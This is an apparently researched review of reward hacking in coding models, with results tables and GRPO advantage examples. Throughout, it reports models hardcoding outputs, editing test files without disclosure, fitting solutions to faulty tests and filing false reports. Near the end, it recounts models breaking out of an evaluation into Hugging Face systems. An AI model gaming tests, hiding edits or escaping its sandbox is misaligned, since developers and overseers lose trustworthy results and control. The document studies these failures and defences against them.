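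Some of the improvement could reflect caution, since the model trained on many fields refused 24% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the comparison model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. The reported error bars cover variation between answers but not between repeated training runs, so they understate the uncertainty in the size of the effect.

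Training on Anthropic's advice conversations or OpenAI's health conversations improved behaviour broadly, even though the situations in them were unlike the tests. The advice conversations lost most of their benefit when Anthropic did not rewrite the answers. OpenAI ran a similar check only on its conversations from many fields, where the benefit depended on the reward for good behaviour. Examples of resisting one kind of temptation produced narrower gains, as did instructions that named one unwanted habit. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* is a partial exception, because it targeted only altered files but also reduced hardcoding on ordinary programming problems.

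None of the broad methods stops a successful exploit from earning reward. Suppose a policy uses an unrepaired exploit in 2% of its 256 attempts per step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is then 3.1 accepted exploits per step. If broad training cuts its use to 0.5%, the exposure falls to 0.8, below the level at which exploits took off first in the maths experiments. That could delay the exploit considerably. But training would still reinforce it whenever it succeeded and honest work did not, so developers would still need to repair the judge.

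## Giving the model a legitimate way out

Sometimes a model cannot earn the reward honestly because the tests are wrong. Suppose one of the five answers in the sudoku test file is misprinted, so a correct solver passes four tests and fails the fifth. The model can still pass by returning the misprinted grid for that puzzle or by editing the test file. If the developers make the file read-only, returning the misprinted grid still works. If they penalize that too, a correct solver still earns nothing, and the model can only earn the reward through an exploit they have overlooked.

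The developers could instead let the model report the misprint and accept the report as a good result. This doesn't make any exploit harder to use, but the model no longer has to choose between failing and cheating. Training on hard problems encourages exploits because honest work rarely earns reward, and a task with a faulty test is the extreme case.

### Blocked goals

Strain theory, which Ozer and Nti apply to AI agents, is a similar idea from criminology. In 1938, Robert Merton described people who accept a goal their society values, such as wealth, but lack a legitimate way to reach it. Some keep the goal and turn to illegitimate means, which he called innovation. Robert Agnew later added other sources of strain, including losing something valued and being treated badly by others. Ozer and Nti match these three kinds of strain to an impossible task, a threat of replacement and repeated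 criticism. If strain drives the behaviour, closing one illegitimate route leaves the strain in place, so the agent is more likely to try another.

Situational crime prevention suggests making offending less necessary by providing a legitimate alternative. Most of the measures in the crime studies made offending harder or riskier instead. The Jersey City police did both by combining arrests with offers of drug treatment, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) draws on situational crime prevention to test a reporting tool for coding models.

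Faulty tests seem to account for much of the hacking on some benchmarks. Nine of the 154 problems that Gabor and colleagues used were ambiguous, and every model hacked far more on those nine. Gabor and colleagues also found that models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but they could not rule out that hacking had simply been displaced to harder tasks.

### A reporting tool and a written policy

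Gomez used the same nine problems. In most of them, the problem allows several answers but the checker accepts only one. In others, the test data contradicts the problem's rules. A model can therefore write a correct program and still fail.

In each condition, eight models attempted each problem five times, for a total of 360 attempts. In four of the conditions, Gomez gave the models a reporting tool, a written policy, both or neither. The tool had fields for the type of issue, an assessment of the problem, the approaches tried and a recommendation for a human reviewer. The policy was a file in the workspace that banned editing tests, hardcoding outputs and any other way of passing without a correct, general solution. In a fifth condition, Gomez gave the models only a short instruction against reward hacking.

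A language model judge checked each final program for hardcoded answers, and a separate check detected any change to the test files.

| Measure | Attempts with hardcoding | Attempts with test edits | Total | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 85 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 54 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 35 | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 4 | 15 | 19 | 5.3% |
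| Short instruction | 17 | 44 | 61 | 16.9% |

Under the policy alone, test edits fell from 35 to 23 and hardcoding fell from 50 to 12. Because hardcoding fell faster, edits rose from 41% to 66% of all hacks. A chart of these shares would look like displacement from hardcoding to editing, even though there were fewer edits.

The policy banned both hardcoding and test edits, so the experiment measured no untargeted exploit whose rate could show displacement or diffusion. Treating hardcoding as the only target would also be wrong. It would give a displacement share of −12/38, or −32%, which looks like diffusion. The detectors covered only those two exploits, so they could have missed a move to something else.

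With the short instruction, hardcoding fell by 33 attempts and edits rose by nine, which is closer to what displacement would produce. But the increase came almost entirely from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose edits rose from 5 to 16 while its hardcoding stayed at 6. In the other seven models combined, hardcoding fell from 44 to 11 and edits fell from 30 to 28, so the models that hardcoded less did not, on the whole, replace hardcoding with edits.

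Gemini 3.5 Flash also hacked more with any single measure than with none. It hacked in 11 of 45 attempts at baseline, 13 with the tool, 14 with the policy and 22 with the short instruction, but only 8 with the tool and policy together. The increases with the tool or the policy alone could easily be chance, but the increase with the short instruction is less likely to be. The model took about 40% more steps under that instruction, which gave it more opportunities to edit the tests.

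Calling these edits hacks often overstates their harm, because many accompanied a correct program. This was true of all 16 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's edits under the short instruction and 70 of the 95 edits in the four main conditions. In those cases, the models had apparently changed a test that was rejecting good work, although they disclosed only three of the 95 edits. If edits with a correct program don't count, the hacking rate falls from 15.3% with neither measure to 3.6% with both, a similar proportional drop.

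### How much the way out contributed

The models used the tool in 59 attempts when they had it alone and in 95 when they also had the policy. Only two of these 154 attempts also contained a hack. Gomez concludes that the tool redirects models from hacking to reporting.

Redirection can explain only some of the reports. With both measures, the models filed 95 reports but hacked in only 66 fewer attempts than with neither, so at least 29 of the reports probably came from attempts in which the model would not have hacked anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports with both measures, but its hacking fell from 11 attempts to 8. Models may also be more likely to report a fault when they would not have hacked anyway.

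The conditions also mixed permission not to finish the task with advice against hacking. Gomez's prompt for the tool described reporting as always preferable to gaming the tests. The prompts for the policy and the short instruction told models to leave a task unfinished if completing it would require a hack, which also gave them a way out. Testing a neutral description of the tool, and a ban without permission to stop, would separate these effects.

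Reporting did not seem to make the models solve fewer problems. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, as judged by checkers that accept every valid answer. With both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, also submitted a correct program in 10 of its 24 reported attempts.

All but one of the reports also correctly identified the fault in the tests. When the tool was available, monitoring the models' reasoning and code comments revealed the fault in 38% of attempts, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. Fixing a reported test removes the reason to hack it, whichever exploit the model would have used.

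Gomez chose models that were fairly prone to hacking. The full experiment left out six of 14 models, all of which hacked in fewer than 8% of attempts, so the baseline rate is higher than it would have been for all 14. The hacking rate also varied from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, and nine problems are too few to show how well the result would apply elsewhere.

### When a test contradicts the specification

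Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification described a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, and said they would accept the task when all tests passed. In half of the attempts, they added a notice that a human auditor would review every file change.

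Each of seven models made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote a solution that passed the contradictory test.

| Model | Edited the test file | Fitted the solution to the test | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 | 97% | 75% |
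| Qwen3.7-Plus | 18 | 65 | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 69 | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 | 95% | 43% |

In 440 of the 467 attempts with cheating, the model left the test file alone and changed its own solution instead. Every model worked under the ban on editing tests, so there is no control to show whether the ban pushed them into this other exploit.

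The ban could have had very different effects and still produced the same results. Suppose that without the ban, the five models that cheated would have edited the tests in 127 attempts, so the ban prevented 100 edits. The displacement share would then depend on how often those models would have fitted their solutions to the tests if there had been no ban.

| Fitted solutions without the ban (hypothetical) | Fitted solutions with the ban | Displacement share |
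|---|---|---|
| 340 | 440 | 100% |
| 390 | 440 | 50% |
| 440 | 440 | 0% |
| 460 | 440 | −20% |

Zhong and colleagues made a more useful comparison with their own impossible tasks. They told models not to modify the tests, then compared cheating rates when the test files were writable and when they were read-only. They counted any pass as cheating, so a complete switch to another exploit would have left the rate unchanged. Read-only files reduced cheating particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, so it can't have replaced all its edits with other exploits. Other models continued to write special cases for the tests or change how comparisons worked. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

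### Pressure, warnings and a clear rule

Ozer and Nti also tested whether pressure made cheating more common, as strain theory predicts. In some attempts they told the model that it had failed repeatedly and been criticized, and in others they threatened it with shutdown. Across GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the message about repeated failure raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while the rate under the shutdown threat was 67%. This is only weak support for the theory, because the planned analysis combined both kinds of pressure and found no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The researchers separated the two only afterwards.

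The auditor notice made cheating look riskier but did not resolve the conflict between the test and the specification. It greatly reduced cheating by Kimi K3 and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often with the notice as without it, although their reasoning in the attempts where they cheated mentioned detection much more often. In one attempt, Qwen edited the test and wrote in its reasoning that a human auditor should understand why the fix was necessary.

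Ozer and Nti then added a rule that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. They told the models to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict in their report, and said this was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in any of the 280 attempts, and in 279 the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. In matching attempts without the rule, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

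This is good evidence against displacement within these tasks. The researchers checked both for edited tests and for solutions that passed the contradictory test, so they would have seen a switch from one exploit to the other. The prompt still said that they would accept the task when all tests passed, so the models still had their original goal.

However, the experiment did not separately test the three parts of the added wording, which set a priority, banned fitting the solution to the test and made reporting acceptable. The wording also described the exact conflict that the models would meet. Developers who don't know that a task is faulty can state a general priority, but they can't anticipate every conflict this precisely.

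### Permission to stop

Letting the model stop is a simpler way out. Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in a task. Submitting it ended the attempt and flagged it for a person. On software tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

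Part of the reduction may have come from models stopping early. In the original setup, a model could submit several solutions and see which tests failed, and it might cheat only after honest attempts had failed. Allowing several submissions raised average cheating from 33% to 38%. A model that stops early has fewer chances to cheat, even if it is no less willing to.

The wording of the task also mattered. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a set of shorter programming problems with contradictory tests. It cheated in 92% of attempts under a loose prompt, but in only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping its code to pass it. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

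In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested both permission to stop and instructions not to use exploits. They gave models a fallback in three settings with impossible tasks. Two were programming problems with an incorrect test. In the third, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and a simple checker would accept an invented answer.

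The fallback greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but made little difference or slightly increased gaming for the others. It worked best in the setting with the empty file, where the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve. Every model then invented answers less than 3% of the time, except Grok 4, which still did so 7% of the time. The fallback generally worked less well on the programming problems, where using it meant giving up the whole problem instead of skipping one part.

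Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told models not to use the exploit available in each of their eight settings. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already seldom gamed the tasks. In one setting, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. The instruction brought gaming there close to zero. The researchers counted reaching the quota by any of these routes as gaming, so switching between them would not have lowered the rate.

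The same instruction had only a small effect on the programming problems. The measure for those problems counted any program that passed the incorrect test, so it does not show whether models ignored the instruction or found another way to fit the test. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because developers won't know every exploit in advance.

A way out may also do little if the prompt makes passing seem more important. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could report. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams whose shared record was still empty. Working in teams could also explain the difference, but in another experiment without the sentence,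 agents working alone cheated only 7% of the time.

Vaid also tested agents that had seen a teammate's cheat get accepted. Adding a note that admitted the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Some models therefore take a legitimate way out much more readily than others.

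### Rewarding honest reports in training

These experiments all test a fixed policy, so they don't show whether a model would keep using a way out if further training rewarded only passing the tests. If a report earns no reward and editing the test file earns a reward of 1, training will reinforce the editing, no matter how clearly the prompt permits the report.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it gives no results for this training. The change follows a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never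 solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it breaks rules. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a reward model scored each confession for completeness and accuracy, and one test used an impossible programming task. The model confesses after it has answered, so this training rewards it for being honest about an exploit rather than for choosing an alternative.

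The size of the reward for reporting would matter. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task with a faulty test. One edits the test file and earns 1, two report the fault, and five fail. GRPO would calculate these advantages.

| Attempt | Reports earn 0 | Reports earn 1 | Reports earn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the test file | 2.65 | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| Reports the fault | −0.38 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
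| Fails without a report | −0.38 | −0.77 | −0.73 |

If reports earn nothing, training discourages them and strongly reinforces the edit. If they earn 1, training reinforces both equally. If they earn 2, training favours reports but still slightly reinforces the edit at first. Once four of the eight attempts are reports, the average reward exceeds 1 and training starts to weaken the edit. If developers also removed the reward for the edit, the policy could still earn reward honestly by reporting, instead of turning to another exploit.

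But reports can become an exploit too. Suppose a model solves a hard but sound task in one in five attempts, and the judge accepts half of its false claims that the tests are broken. If a report gets the same reward as a solution, a false report gets more reward on average than an honest attempt. Blocking test edits could then shift the model's gaming to false reports. Almost all the reports in Gomez's experiment were accurate, but the models received no reward for them and every problem had a known fault.

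Researchers could measure this risk by retraining a model on a mix of tasks with working tests and tasks whose tests they had deliberately broken. They could train copies of the same policy with a block on test edits, a reward for accurate reports, both, or neither. They could then count false reports on the tasks with working tests, along with every other exploit, to see whether the way out had reduced gaming or just changed its form.
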